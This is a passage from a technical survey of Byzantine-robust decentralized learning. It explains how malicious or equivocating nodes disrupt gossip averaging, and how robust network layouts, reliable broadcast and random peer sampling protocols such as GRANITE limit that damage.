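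With seven bad nodes instead of five, the figures are about 2.3 and 1.75. In larger networks, the Byzantine figure can grow without limit as the bad nodes approach half the total, while the poisoning figure stays near or below 2. The paper also constructs data for which generalisation error is exactly proportional to stability, so the difference carries over to performance on new data.

When fewer than a third of the nodes are bad, it is not yet known whether Byzantine nodes cause more instability than poisoned ones by more than a constant factor. In a numerical test with 15 nodes, a tailored Byzantine attack caused a larger generalisation error than the worst data poisoning for every number of bad nodes from one to seven. A gap larger than a constant factor has been proved only from a third upwards. This limits its relevance to peer-to-peer learning, because agreement without signatures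 is impossible once a third of the nodes are Byzantine, and many peer-to-peer protocols stop working at that point.

The result is compatible with that of Farhadkhani and colleagues because the two papers analyse different parts of the total error. Performance on new data depends on how well the algorithm fits the training data and on how well that fit carries over. The fit depends on how accurately each step follows the average honest gradient, and the worst poisoned data can distort that direction about as badly as false messages can. How well the fit carries over depends on how strongly the model reacts to individual data points, and here adaptive messages do more harm than poisoned data. Farhadkhani and colleagues also let honest nodes draw new data at every step, whereas the stability analysis uses a fixed training set that nodes reuse.

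### What one arbitrary message does to averaging

The guarantee for averaging disappears if a node can do more than change labels. In the example with the numbers 1 to 9, suppose all ten nodes are connected to each other and node 10 behaves in one of four ways:

| Behaviour of node 10 | Averaging settles at | Trimming settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Flips its label to 9 and follows the protocol | 5.4 | 5.5 |
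| Invents the value 1,005 and follows the protocol | 105 | 5.5 |
| Always sends 9 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Always sends 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.5 |

In the second row, node 10 has only a tenth of the influence, but its invented gradient is 1,000 away from the honest average, so $\delta A$ is 100. In the third row, node 10 sends a plausible value, but the network ends up at that value because node 10 ignores its neighbours, like the stubborn node in the ring. A larger network would slow this but not prevent it.

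## Network connections and conflicting messages

When every node follows the protocol, gossip averaging reaches agreement on any connected network, meaning one in which a message can travel from any node to any other through intermediaries. Having only a single link between two halves of the network slows agreement but does not prevent it. Filtering removes this guarantee because a node may discard the only models that carry information from elsewhere, as in the dumbbell network. Agreement then depends on how many links each node has to other parts of the network.

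### How a filter can split a connected network

*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a network that looks very well connected but still fails. The nodes form two equal groups, and each node is linked to every other node in its own group and to exactly one node in the other. With eight nodes, an attacker would have to remove four of them to cut the network in two.

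Suppose nodes 1 to 4 hold 0, nodes 5 to 8 hold 10, and all of them use the local filtering rule with $F=1$. Node 1 receives three 0s from its group and a 10 from its partner. It drops the 10 as the highest value above its own and averages the 0s. Node 5 drops its partner's 0 in the same way. No value changes, although all eight nodes are honest. Plain averaging would bring every node to 5. Gradient steps do not help if the best value is 0 for the first group's data and 10 for the second's. Larger groups do not help either, because each node still has only one neighbour outside its group.

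The property that matters is therefore how many outside neighbours a single node has. For a set $S$ of nodes, let $X_S^r$ contain the nodes in $S$ that have at least $r$ neighbours outside $S$. A network is $r$-robust if, for every two non-empty sets $S_1$ and $S_2$ with no node in common,

$$|X_{S_1}^r|+|X_{S_2}^r|\ge 1.$$

A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one node in the groups has $r$ or more neighbours outside its own group. The network above is only 1-robust.

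An attacker might corrupt that one well-placed node. A network is $(r,s)$-robust if every such pair of sets meets at least one of three conditions:

$$X_{S_1}^r=S_1,\qquad X_{S_2}^r=S_2,\qquad |X_{S_1}^r|+|X_{S_2}^r|\ge s.$$

Either every node in one of the groups has $r$ outside neighbours, or at least $s$ nodes across the two groups do.

Rearranging the four links between the groups shows the difference. Node 1 now connects to nodes 5 and 6, node 2 connects to nodes 7 and 8, and nodes 3 and 4 have no outside links. Removing nodes 1 and 2 would split this network, so it is less well connected than before, but it is 2-robust. Nodes 1 and 2 each receive two 10s and drop only one, so their values rise, and the values of nodes 3 and 4 rise after them. Each node in the second group drops the one low value it receives and stays at 10, so all eight nodes end up agreeing on 10.

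Now suppose node 1 is malicious and always sends 0 to everyone. Node 2 still keeps one of the 10s it receives and rises to about 3.3. But nodes 3 and 4 each receive only one value above 0, from node 2, and discard it. They stay at 0 and the second group stays at 10. In the sets {1, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, only node 1, which is malicious, has two neighbours outside its own set, so the network is not (2,2)-robust.

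| Links between the two groups | Robustness | What the filter guarantees with *F* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One per node | 1-robust | Nothing, even if every node is honest |
| Two each from nodes 1 and 2 | 2-robust | Agreement if every node is honest |
| Two per node | (2,2)-robust | Agreement despite one malicious node |
| Three per node | 3-robust | Agreement despite one Byzantine node |

The last two rows are cases of theorems that Sundaram and Gharesifard proved for filtering combined with shrinking gradient steps. Against F-total malicious nodes, $(F+1,F+1)$-robustness is necessary and sufficient for the honest nodes to agree. Without it, an attacker can corrupt a few well-placed nodes and cause a stalemate like the one above.

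Against F-local Byzantine nodes, $(2F+1)$-robustness is sufficient. If the false values that pass the filter are rewritten as weighted averages of honest values, each honest node gives substantial weight to all but at most $2F$ of its neighbours. A node with $2F+1$ neighbours outside its group therefore always receives some honest information from outside. The condition is not necessary, because the network with two links per node also withstands one Byzantine node, although it is not 3-robust. Whichever node is Byzantine, any two disjoint groups of honest nodes include a node with two honest neighbours outside its own group, and the filter cannot discard both.

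Robust networks need many links. Lee and Panagou cite the result that a network of $n$ nodes can be at most $\lceil n/2\rceil$-robust. For ten nodes, the maximum robustness of 5 is enough for four malicious nodes, but the Byzantine theorem covers only two. Lee and Panagou also prove that a network with an odd number of nodes can reach the maximum only if more than half of its nodes are all connected to each other. In a nine-node network, this group must have at least six nodes.

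Checking whether a given network is robust is also hard. Zhang and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-complete, which means that no efficient method for all networks is known. Random networks are more favourable. If every pair of nodes has a link with the same probability, $r$-robustness appears at about the same density of links as ordinary $r$-connectivity, where it takes the removal of $r$ nodes to split the network. The threshold probability is

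$$\frac{\ln n+(r-1)\ln\ln n}{n}.$$

For 1,000 nodes, this gives an average of about 7 neighbours per node for a connected network and 11 for a 3-robust one.

### Agreement on a poor or unstable model

A robust network brings honest nodes to a common value, but that value may be a poor model and may never settle. In an example from Sundaram and Gharesifard, five nodes are all connected to each other. Three have their optimum at 0, the fourth has its at 9, and the fifth is malicious.

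While the malicious node copies the first three nodes, those three discard the fourth node's value as too high, and all the nodes drift towards 0. Once the fourth node is close to the others, the malicious node switches to a value above the fourth node's. The first three then discard the malicious value and keep the fourth node's, so the honest nodes move towards a compromise between 0 and 9. The malicious node then goes back to copying. Repeating this cycle forever makes the honest nodes swing back and forth together.

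The network's layout also limits accuracy. Suppose 75 core nodes are all connected to each other, and 25 outer nodes each connect to three core nodes that no other outer node uses. This network is 3-robust, so it can withstand one Byzantine node in every honest node's neighbourhood. But no core node has more than one outer neighbour, so all 25 outer nodes could be Byzantine under this assumption. If the core nodes have their optimum at 0 and the outer nodes report 12, any algorithm that always stays within the range of honest optima must output 0, even when the outer nodes are honest and the correct answer is 3.

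### What conflicting messages add

A fully connected network of three nodes isolates the effect of equivocation. Nodes 1 and 2 are honest and hold the values 0 and 10. Node 3 is the attacker, and the honest nodes filter with $F=1$.

If node 3 must send both of them the same value, it cannot keep them apart:

- If it sends 0, node 2 receives two 0s, drops one and moves down.
- If it sends 10, node 1 receives two 10s, drops one and moves up.
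- If it sends 5, nodes 1 and 2 drop each other's values and both move towards 5.

But if node 3 sends 0 to node 1 and 10 to node 2, node 1 drops the 10 from honest node 2 and node 2 drops the 0 from honest node 1, so neither ever changes its value.

The two theorems have different conditions because a Byzantine node can appear to belong to two groups that the proof for malicious nodes keeps separate. That proof sorts all nodes by value into a high group and a low group, and a malicious node can belong to only one of them because it has only one value.

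*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) treats inconsistent messages as a sign of an attack rather than a benign fault, which it describes as producing wrong but consistent information. However, the SRI researchers mentioned earlier designed for hardware faults that produce conflicting reports.

### Exact consensus over wires and radio

The extra requirements that equivocation imposes are known precisely for a related problem called exact consensus. Each node starts with a 0 or a 1. After a finite number of rounds, all honest nodes must output the same bit, which must be the starting bit of at least one honest node. Unlike nodes that use a local filter, these nodes have the layout of the whole network and forward each other's messages.

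*Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya, 2019) compares point-to-point links, which allow equivocation (sending conflicting messages to different neighbours), with local broadcast, in which all of a node's neighbours receive whatever it sends. The table gives necessary and sufficient conditions for exact consensus with up to $F$ Byzantine nodes. Connectivity is the smallest number of nodes whose removal would split the network.

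| Byzantine nodes | Point-to-point links | Local broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | At least 3*F* + 1 nodes, connectivity 2*F* + 1 | Connectivity ⌊3*F*/2⌋ + 1, at least 2*F* neighbours per node |
| 1 | At least 4 nodes, connectivity 3 | Connectivity 2, at least 2 neighbours per node |
| 2 | At least 7 nodes, connectivity 5 | Connectivity 4, at least 4 neighbours per node |

A network of ten nodes needs at least 15 point-to-point links to withstand one Byzantine node, but with local broadcast a ring with ten links is enough. To withstand two Byzantine nodes, the network needs at least 25 point-to-point links, or 20 links with local broadcast.

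Connectivity of $2F+1$ gives any two nodes $2F+1$ routes that share no intermediate nodes. If at most $F$ nodes are Byzantine, at most $F$ of these routes can contain one, so the receiver can accept the version of the message that arrives on most routes. Local broadcast needs fewer routes because a node's neighbours all receive what it sends and can detect tampering.

Khan and colleagues give the example of five nodes in a ring, at most one of which is Byzantine. Node 1 sends a message to node 4 by two routes, through nodes 2 and 3 and through node 5. If both copies match, node 4 can trust them. If node 3 alters the message, node 2 overhears the altered version and tells node 1. Node 1 cannot tell whether node 3 tampered with the message or node 2 is lying, but one of them must be Byzantine. Node 5 is therefore honest, and node 1 can trust anything node 4 sends through it. In both cases,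 communication between nodes 1 and 4 is reliable in at least one direction.

Each node needs $2F$ neighbours for a similar reason. If it had only $2F-1$, the $F$ liars could form a majority of them.

The general algorithm runs one phase for each possible set of up to $F$ suspects. In each phase, every node floods its current bit through the network, and the others ignore routes that pass through the suspects. A node changes its bit only if $F+1$ separate routes from different nodes deliver the same value, because at least one of those routes must contain only honest nodes. In the phase where the suspects include all the Byzantine nodes, the honest nodes reach agreement. Later phases cannot undo this agreement, since an honest node can only adopt a bit that some honest node already holds.

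With 20 nodes and $F=3$, the general algorithm runs 20 rounds for each of 1,351 sets of suspects, so agreeing on one bit takes about 27,000 rounds. A faster algorithm takes a number of rounds proportional to $n$ but requires connectivity of $2F$. For one or two Byzantine nodes, this connectivity is no more than the general algorithm requires.

Khan and colleagues also cover networks in which only $t$ of the $F$ Byzantine nodes can equivocate. The required connectivity is then

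$$\Big\lfloor\frac{3(F-t)}{2}\Big\rfloor+2t+1,$$

and, if $t$ is at least 1, every set of up to $t$ nodes must have at least $2F+1$ neighbours outside it. With $F=2$, one equivocating node leaves the required connectivity at 4 but raises the minimum number of neighbours per node from 4 to 5. A second raises the connectivity to 5.

On the five-node ring, local filtering can fail to reach agreement even without an attacker, because each node receives values only from its immediate neighbours. If the nodes hold 0, 0, 10, 10 and 5 in order around the ring and filter with $F=1$, no node ever changes its value. Exact consensus succeeds on the same ring despite one malicious node.

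These theorems do not carry over directly to learning. Nodes training a model can use exact consensus or broadcast to agree on what each one sent, but they still have to decide how much weight to give an honest node with unusual data.

### Removing equivocation

A shared radio medium prevents equivocation without extra messages if all neighbours receive each transmission identically. A node can still transmit two contradictory versions of a message one after the other. *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan and Vaidya, 2019) handles this by having neighbours forward only the first version they receive, which is the same for all of them.

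On separate links, nodes can sign their messages and cross-check them. Each receiver forwards the signed message to the others, and two conflicting messages with the same signature prove that the sender equivocated. Nodes must wait for this extra exchange before they use the model, and the receivers need some way to reach each other. He et al. object that signature authentication needs quadratic communication and a globally unique identity for every node, known to all the others. They consider this impossible in general networks.

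Reliable broadcast works without signatures if $n>3F$. In the standard protocol, the sender sends its message to every node, and each node echoes the first version it receives to all the others. A node declares itself ready for a version once more than $(n+F)/2$ nodes have echoed it, or once $F+1$ nodes have declared themselves ready for it. It accepts the version once $2F+1$ nodes have declared themselves ready for it.

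With ten nodes and $F=3$, a version needs seven echoes to succeed, so two conflicting versions would need 14. The seven honest nodes echo only once each, and the three Byzantine nodes can echo both versions, which makes at most 13 echoes in total. The two versions therefore cannot both succeed.

The next table counts the messages when ten fully connected nodes each share one model.

| Method | Messages per round of learning |
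|---|---|
| Point-to-point links, no protection | 90 |
| Shared radio medium | 10 transmissions |
| Signatures with cross-checking | 810 |
| Reliable broadcast | 1,890 |

Nodes can reduce these totals by combining their confirmations of all ten models into one message per link. Signatures then take 180 messages and reliable broadcast takes 270. Confirmations can also carry a short digest instead of the full model. The overhead can still be high in practice. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured a tenfold slowdown for large models.

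Even when the protocol prevents equivocation, receivers still need to filter the models they get, because a node that sends everyone the same poisoned model passes all of these checks.

### How much Byzantine weight a network can bear

He et al. point out that robustness conditions based on counting neighbours cannot easily account for the weights nodes give each other, and do not show how long agreement will take. The number of Byzantine nodes can be just as uninformative. In one of their proofs, two large groups of honest nodes are joined by a single link, and one Byzantine node is linked to both groups. The first group holds 0. In one case, the second group also holds 0 and the Byzantine node imitates a similar group that holds 1. In the other, the second group holds 1 and the Byzantine node imitates a group that holds 0. In both cases, the first group sees one neighbouring group that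 appears to hold 0 and another that appears to hold 1, and it cannot tell which is real.

The first group cannot tell these two cases apart, but the correct average is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Its estimate must therefore be off by at least 0.25 in one of them, however many honest nodes there are. A single attacker with two links can cause this error because the groups have so little other contact.

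Gaucher and colleagues measure that contact by the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph, which is the network that remains after deleting the Byzantine nodes and their links. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight of the link between nodes $i$ and $j$. Unlike the entries of a mixing matrix, these weights need not add up to one. The algebraic connectivity is

$$\mu=\min_{x}\;\frac{\sum_{\text{links }ij}w_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2}{\sum_{i\in H}x_i^2},$$

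where the minimum is over all ways of giving the honest nodes numbers that add up to zero but are not all zero. It compares the disagreement across links with the disagreement in the whole network. If the nodes form two groups with few links between them, the groups can hold very different values while most links join equal ones, so $\mu$ is small.

With all weights equal to one, $\mu$ is $h$ when the $h$ honest nodes are all connected to each other. If there are two groups of equal size, each fully connected internally, and each node has $k$ links to the other group, spread evenly, then $\mu$ is $2k$. Assigning $+1$ to one group and $-1$ to the other gives this value, regardless of group size.

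Let $b$ be the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours around any honest node. Gaucher and colleagues prove that no guarantee based on $\mu$ and $b$ alone is possible when

$$2b\ge\mu.$$

The Byzantine weight must therefore stay below $\mu/2$. This rules out even the weak guarantee described earlier, that honest models move closer to their mean on average.

The proof expands the three-node example into three groups of $m$ nodes each. Every node connects to all the others in its own group and to $k$ nodes in each of the other two. One group is Byzantine, so every honest node has $k$ Byzantine neighbours. The honest subgraph has $\mu=2k$, which puts the network exactly at the limit.

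Suppose the first group holds 0, the second reports 0 and the third reports 10. If the third group is lying, all honest nodes already hold the correct average and any movement would make their models worse, so the first group must stay at 0. Because it receives the same messages if the second group is lying, it must stay at 0 in that case too.

Suppose the first two groups are honest and hold 0 and 10. The Byzantine group reports 0 to the first and 10 to the second. The messages each honest group receives require it to keep its current value, so communication brings the two groups no closer to agreement. This attack works against any algorithm, even one that knows the whole network, but only because the Byzantine nodes can equivocate.

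In a fully connected network, the limit becomes the familiar requirement that fewer than a third of the nodes are Byzantine. Some networks may tolerate more than $\mu/2$, because the theorem shows only that at least one network fails at the limit. Guaranteeing this for a particular network would require more information about its layout.

Gaucher and colleagues' practical clipping threshold provably works when $4b<\mu$, which is half the Byzantine weight that the upper bound allows. An earlier guarantee, for the IOS filter, required $8b\sqrt{h}\le\mu$. The number of honest nodes in this condition makes it increasingly restrictive as networks grow. In a fully connected network, the three conditions allow the following numbers of Byzantine nodes:

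| Condition | 100 honest nodes | 10,000 honest nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound: 2*b* < *μ* | 49 | 4,999 |
| Practical clipping: 4*b* < *μ* | 24 | 2,499 |
| Earlier IOS guarantee: 8*b*√*h* ≤ *μ* | 1 | 12 |

One round of practical clipping multiplies the mean squared distance from the original honest average by at most

$$1-\eta(\mu-4b),$$

where $\eta$ controls how far nodes move towards their neighbours. It must be no larger than one divided by the largest value that the ratio defining $\mu$ can take. In a network of two groups of 13 honest nodes, with eight links from each node to the other group, $\mu$ is 16 and $\eta$ can be about 0.04. The factor is then 0.52 if each honest node has one Byzantine neighbour and 0.84 if it has three. With four, the guarantee disappears.

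Repeating the round brings the honest nodes to agreement, but each round can also shift their average slightly. Even with one Byzantine neighbour per node in this network, the proven limit on the total shift is larger than the original spread of the models. Repeating the round until the nodes agree closely may therefore make their average less accurate.

Delays also reduce the margin. If nodes proceed without waiting for messages that carry up to $b$ of the weight, the simplest version of the guarantee requires $8b<\mu$.

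### Attacks that drive honest nodes apart

An attacker who can equivocate does not need a false model that looks plausible to the whole network. It can take each neighbour's own model and push it slightly in a direction chosen for that neighbour. Node $i$ then receives

$$x_i+\zeta_i a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the direction and $\zeta_i$ is small enough for the message to get past the filter.

In the Dissensus attack, which He and colleagues introduced, the direction is the opposite of the one in which the honest neighbours pull:

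$$a_i=\sum_{j\in H}w_{ij}(x_i-x_j).$$

He et al. tested it on a dumbbell network, with Byzantine nodes attached at both ends of the link between the two groups. As the Byzantine nodes' weight increased, the accuracy of models trained with clipping dropped sharply. At high weights, the average of all the honest models did worse than the average within either group. The groups had in effect stopped influencing each other and were converging to different models.

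Gaucher and colleagues argue that Dissensus is short-sighted, because it maximises disagreement only in the next round. Their Spectral Heterogeneity attack aims at the disagreement that will last longest. It uses the Fiedler vector $e$, which is the set of numbers that gives the minimum in the definition of $\mu$, scaled so that its squares add up to one. The signs of these numbers divide the network at its weakest point. The attack sets

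$$a_i=e_i\sum_{j\in H}e_jx_j,$$

which pushes the nodes on one side up and those on the other side down.

In the original eight-node network, where each node has one link to the other group, Dissensus and Spectral Heterogeneity can push the same node in opposite directions. Suppose nodes 1 to 4 hold 3, 0, 0 and 0, and nodes 5 to 8 all hold 10. Node 1's own group pulls it down by a total of 9, and its neighbour in the other group pulls it up by 7. Dissensus opposes the net downward pull, so it pushes node 1 up, towards the other group. Spectral Heterogeneity pushes all four nodes in the first group down and all four in the second group up, which widens the gap between the groups.

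Gaucher and colleagues tested attacks on 26 honest nodes learning to recognise handwritten digits, and practical clipping held up. Spectral Heterogeneity was more disruptive than Dissensus or "A little is enough" against IOS, ClippedGossip with its adaptive threshold, and the rule that discards the farthest neighbours. The researchers conclude that connectivity was the main limit on robustness in this fairly simple task.

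He et al. recommend adding random links to strengthen such networks. In their dumbbell network, a second link between the groups raised $1-\rho$ from 0.0154 to 0.0286, which speeds up gossip averaging.

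## Choosing which peers to hear from

Adding random links to a fixed network removes some of its weak points. In other protocols, every node draws new partners each round, which keeps any weak point from lasting.

### Random meetings among honest nodes

In *Epidemic Learning* (de Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023), each node takes a training step, sends its model to $s$ nodes chosen at random from the whole network, and averages the models it receives with its own. With $s=7$, one node's model can influence 8 nodes after one round and 64 after two, so in a network of 96 it can reach almost every node within three rounds.

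If every node has exactly $s$ partners per round, one round of averaging multiplies the mean squared distance from the network average, in expectation, by

$$\frac{1}{s+1}\Big(1-\frac{s}{n-1}\Big).$$

This is 0.12 for 96 nodes with seven partners each, and 0.125 for 10,000 nodes, so mixing hardly slows as the network grows. On a ring, the number of rounds needed grows with $n^2$.

Giving every node exactly $s$ partners requires a coordinator. In the fully decentralised version, nodes draw their partners independently, so some receive more models than others and the columns of the mixing matrix no longer sum to one. The network average then shifts a little in each round, but in no particular direction.

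De Vos and colleagues trained 96 nodes on CIFAR-10 with unevenly divided data. The last column shows how much data each node sent before accuracy reached 64.32%, the fixed network's best result.

| Partners | Best accuracy | Data sent per node |
|---|---|---|
| All 95 others | 68.67% | 30.54 GiB |
| 7, fixed | 64.32% | 7.03 GiB |
| 7, new each round, coordinated | 66.56% | 4.12 GiB |
| 7, new each round, drawn independently | 66.14% | 4.37 GiB |

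With evenly divided data, the advantage over the fixed network almost disappeared.

### Why push helps attackers

Honest nodes push to $s$ peers, but a Byzantine node can push to everyone. In a network of 100 nodes, ten of them Byzantine, with $s=15$, an honest node receives about 13.5 honest models and ten hostile ones per round. Including its own model, about 41% of what it combines is hostile. With 1,000 nodes, 100 of them Byzantine, it still receives about 13.5 honest models but 100 hostile ones. De Vos and colleagues suggest that busy nodes could stop accepting models after a set number, but attackers could use up that quota by sending first.

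Under pull, each node draws $s$ peers itself and asks them for their models. An attacker can answer only if the node draws it, so a node receives about 1.5 hostile models on average in both networks.

*Adversarially-Robust Gossip Algorithms for Approximate Quantile and Mean Computations* (Haeupler, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contrast for single numbers. In a classic push protocol, each node sends half its value to a random peer, and one extremely large value is enough to ruin everyone's average. In the paper's pull protocol for finding a median, each node repeatedly replaces its value with the median of three values it has pulled. If 10% of the nodes are hostile, two or more of the three values are false only 2.8% of the time in the first round. But the proof guarantees an answer within ten percentage points of the middle rank only when the adversary controls no more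 than 0.7% of the nodes.

With pull, however, an attacker can delay its reply to keep the node waiting. If honest nodes always reply on time, the node can ignore late replies. In an asynchronous network, honest replies may also be late, so the node can't safely ignore them. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) leaves that case open.

### Counting the attackers in a sample

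El Mrini and colleagues built a Byzantine-tolerant version of Epidemic Learning in which nodes pull models from their peers. In each round, an honest node computes a gradient on a small batch of data, updates its momentum and takes a training step. It then samples $s$ peers, requests their models and combines them with its own using a robust aggregation rule.

The rule needs to know how many hostile models to expect. If $b$ of the $n$ nodes are Byzantine, the number $k$ in one sample follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement:

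$$\Pr(k)=\binom{b}{k}\binom{n-1-b}{s-k}\Big/\binom{n-1}{s}.$$

One bad draw can damage a node's model, and the damage can then spread, so the average number of adversaries in a sample is of little use. El Mrini and colleagues instead look for a number $\hat b$ such that, with high probability, no honest node's sample of $s$ peers contains more than $\hat b$ adversaries in any round of training. They call $\hat b/(s+1)$ the effective adversarial fraction, and it must stay below one half.

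In their main example, $n=100$, $b=10$ and $s=15$, and training lasts 200 rounds. The 90 honest nodes make 18,000 draws in total, which the formula divides as follows:

| Attackers among the 15 peers | Share of draws | Expected number in 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 95.8% | 17,240 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 641 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 107 |
| 6 | 0.06% | 11 |
| 7 | 0.004% | 0.7 |
| 8 or more | 0.00015% | 0.03 |

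El Mrini and colleagues set $\hat b$ to 7, so the aggregation rule has to allow for up to 7 hostile models out of 16 in every round. The effective adversarial fraction is therefore 0.44, although only a tenth of the nodes are Byzantine and a typical sample contains one or two of them. A trimmed mean set for 7 hostile models discards 14 of the 16 values of each parameter.

There is still about a 2.6% chance that some honest node draws eight or more attackers in at least one of the 200 training rounds and loses its honest majority. Training for 2,000 rounds would raise this to about 23%. With 200 rounds but an eleventh attacker, it would be about 8.5%. El Mrini and colleagues treat ten attackers as the limit for this setting, but the risk rises gradually, so the limit depends on how much risk the designer accepts.

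The adversary may know every draw and tailor its lies accordingly. It may even corrupt different nodes from one round to the next. But it has to choose which nodes to corrupt before each draw, because an attacker who could corrupt ten nodes afterwards would take over ten of a victim's 15 peers.

### Cost and proof

If each of $n$ nodes hears from $s$ peers, a round takes $ns$ model transfers, compared with $n(n-1)$ if every node hears from every other. With 100 nodes and $s = 15$, that is 1,500 transfers instead of 9,900. El Mrini and colleagues prove that, for a fixed share of attackers, $s$ needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$, so the number of transfers per round is of order $n\log n$ instead of $n^2$.

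For 10% attackers, 200 rounds and a 99% chance of success, their formula gives 545 peers per node in a network of 1,000 and 683 in a network of 100,000. In a network of 100, the result exceeds the number of peers available. They therefore choose $s$ by simulation, drawing samples for every honest node in every round and recording the largest number of attackers in any sample.

In one simulated network of 100,000 nodes with 10% attackers, hearing from 30 peers per node was enough to preserve an honest majority. That takes 3 million transfers per round, compared with 10 billion if every node heard from every other. The paper counts 10,000 corrupted nodes and 80,000 honest ones, which leaves 10,000 unaccounted for. By the hypergeometric formula, the honest count should be 90,000. With that count, the chance that any node draws a majority of attackers in 200 rounds is about 6%, whereas with 20,000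 attackers and 80,000 honest nodes it would happen more than 800 times.

The conditions of the convergence proof are harder to meet than the simulations suggest. The proof bounds the remaining squared gradient by a term of order $\frac{\hat b+1}{s+1}G^2$, which is close to the unavoidable error of order $\frac{b}{n}G^2$ when the effective adversarial fraction is close to the true one. But it requires a robustness coefficient $\kappa$ below one sixth. By the lower bound given earlier, no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $\hat b/(s+1-2\hat b)$, which is 3.5 for seven liars among 16 models. The proof can therefore apply only if less than an eighth of every sample is hostile. With ten attackers among 100 nodes, each node would have to draw at least 80 peers, which removes most of the benefit of sampling.

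### Results with few peers

The evidence for small samples therefore comes from experiments. El Mrini and colleagues tested three attacks, including "A little is enough", and let the attackers see the honest models in a node's sample before they created their own.

| Dataset | Nodes | Attackers | Peers drawn | Effective adversarial fraction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10 | 15 | 0.44 | Very high |
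| MNIST | 30 | 6 | 15 | 0.375 | Very high |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 0.43 | Close to 75% |

On CIFAR-10, drawing six peers worked as well as hearing from all 19, with less than a third of the traffic. A node draws all three attackers about once in 48 rounds, which comes to roughly 700 times over the whole run, so the filter often had to handle samples in which three of seven models were hostile. The data in this test were divided fairly evenly, but the method also held up in further runs with more uneven data.

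El Mrini and colleagues compared their random sampling method with clipping and other filters on fixed random networks with the same communication budget. Random sampling was more accurate on MNIST, especially when nodes had few partners, and the advantage was clearest for the worst-performing honest node. A node in a fixed network may be surrounded by attackers throughout training, but random sampling gives it new partners each round.

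### When nobody has a complete list

These results assume that every node can sample uniformly from all participants and reach each of them equally easily. That is realistic in a data centre, but on an open network with thousands of participants, a node usually has only a short list of other nodes, called its view. It regularly updates this view by swapping entries with the nodes on it, a process known as peer sampling.

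Attackers can bias this process before nodes exchange any models. An honest node with a view of 20 might pass on 18 honest names and 2 hostile ones, while an attacker passes on 20 hostile names and does so more often. In a hub attack, the attackers exploit this to appear in far more views than they would under uniform sampling. In an eclipse attack, they fill one victim's entire view. Johansen and colleagues (2015) observe that errors in membership information can cripple any fault tolerance built on top of it. Once attackers bias the views, the hypergeometric count no longer applies because the draws are not uniform.

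In *Brahms*, Bortnikov, Gurevich and colleagues (2008) showed how to draw a nearly uniform sample from a biased stream of names. Each slot in a node's sample has its own random ranking function, which gives every name a fixed score, and the slot keeps the lowest-scoring name received so far. Repeating a name doesn't change its score, so an attacker gains nothing by sending the same name many times. Once a node has received every name at least once, each name is equally likely to hold a given slot.

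If the ranking functions never changed, the views would eventually settle into a fixed network. *BASALT* (2021), a later protocol that uses similar rankings, therefore replaces its functions from time to time. On average, attackers make up about the same share of its samples as they do of the network.

### Remembering every name

Belal, Maouche and colleagues (2025), in *GRANITE*, argue that a low average share of attackers among a node's peers is not enough for learning. Earlier protocols were designed to spread messages, and a message gets through as long as each node eventually has an honest contact. In learning, a single round with too many attackers can poison a model that then spreads to other nodes. When a BASALT node replaces a ranking function, it has no record of the peers it saw earlier, so attackers can temporarily take over its view by flooding it.

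In GRANITE, nodes keep every name they have ever received and apply new ranking functions to the whole history. Suppose a node already knows all $B$ attackers but only $C(t)$ of the $h$ honest nodes after $t$ rounds. The expected share of attackers in its view is then

$$B(t)=\frac{B}{B+C(t)},\qquad C(t)=h-(h-C(0))\,e^{-\alpha t/h},$$

where $\alpha$ is the average number of honest names that arrive per round, including repeats. More flooding cannot increase this share, because the node already knows every attacker, while each new honest name reduces it. With 300 nodes, 30 of them attackers, and 18 honest names known at the start, the formula gives 62% at first, 17% after 20 rounds and 10.2% after 100. The measured share was lower early on, peaking at about 32% under the heaviest flooding, and came close to 10% within about 20 rounds.

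Storing the history takes memory, but Belal and colleagues think machines that can train models have enough for it. In *Hopper* (2026), nodes instead use bounded memory and correct the bias together.

GRANITE nodes also use the estimated share of attackers to set a limit on how many hostile models their filter should expect. For a view of 20 peers, a 10% share and a permitted failure rate of one in 1,000, the limit is 12, although the average is only 2. An exact binomial calculation gives 7 at the same failure rate, but 270 honest nodes would then exceed the limit a total of about 11 times in 100 rounds, so the extra margin is useful. With 30% attackers, the formula gives 19 out of 20 even after the share has fallen as far as it can, so the limit no longer adapts and the filter keeps only one model.

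Belal and colleagues tested BASALT and GRANITE with 300 nodes and views of 20 peers, while attackers flooded the network with names and sent false models. On MNIST with 10% attackers, BASALT failed under one of the two attacks, even when its filter allowed for six times the expected number of hostile models. When it kept only one model per round, BASALT reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 91%, compared with 93% for GRANITE.

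With 30% attackers, BASALT collapsed even when nodes kept only one model. After 40 rounds, about 60% of the honest nodes were no longer reachable from all the others. GRANITE stayed close to the attack-free result in most tests. On a dataset of shopping records, however, clipping performed poorly under one attack, and only discarding the farthest models worked well. Since both protocols kept roughly one model per round at this level, GRANITE's advantage probably came from better sampling.

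No one has yet proved that learning with GRANITE converges. With 30% attackers, the theory behind its filters would require more than 180 neighbours per node for clipping, nine times as many as the tests used. Nodes also need to know the number of attackers, or an upper limit on it.

### Drawing hubs by lot

Some networks deliberately give a few nodes a larger role. In the Elevator protocol, each node collects its neighbours' lists and connects to the ten names that appear most often. Within about four cycles, every node is connected to the same ten hubs, which can then distribute models quickly. But unlike Brahms, which ignores repetition, Elevator favours nodes whose names are repeated often.

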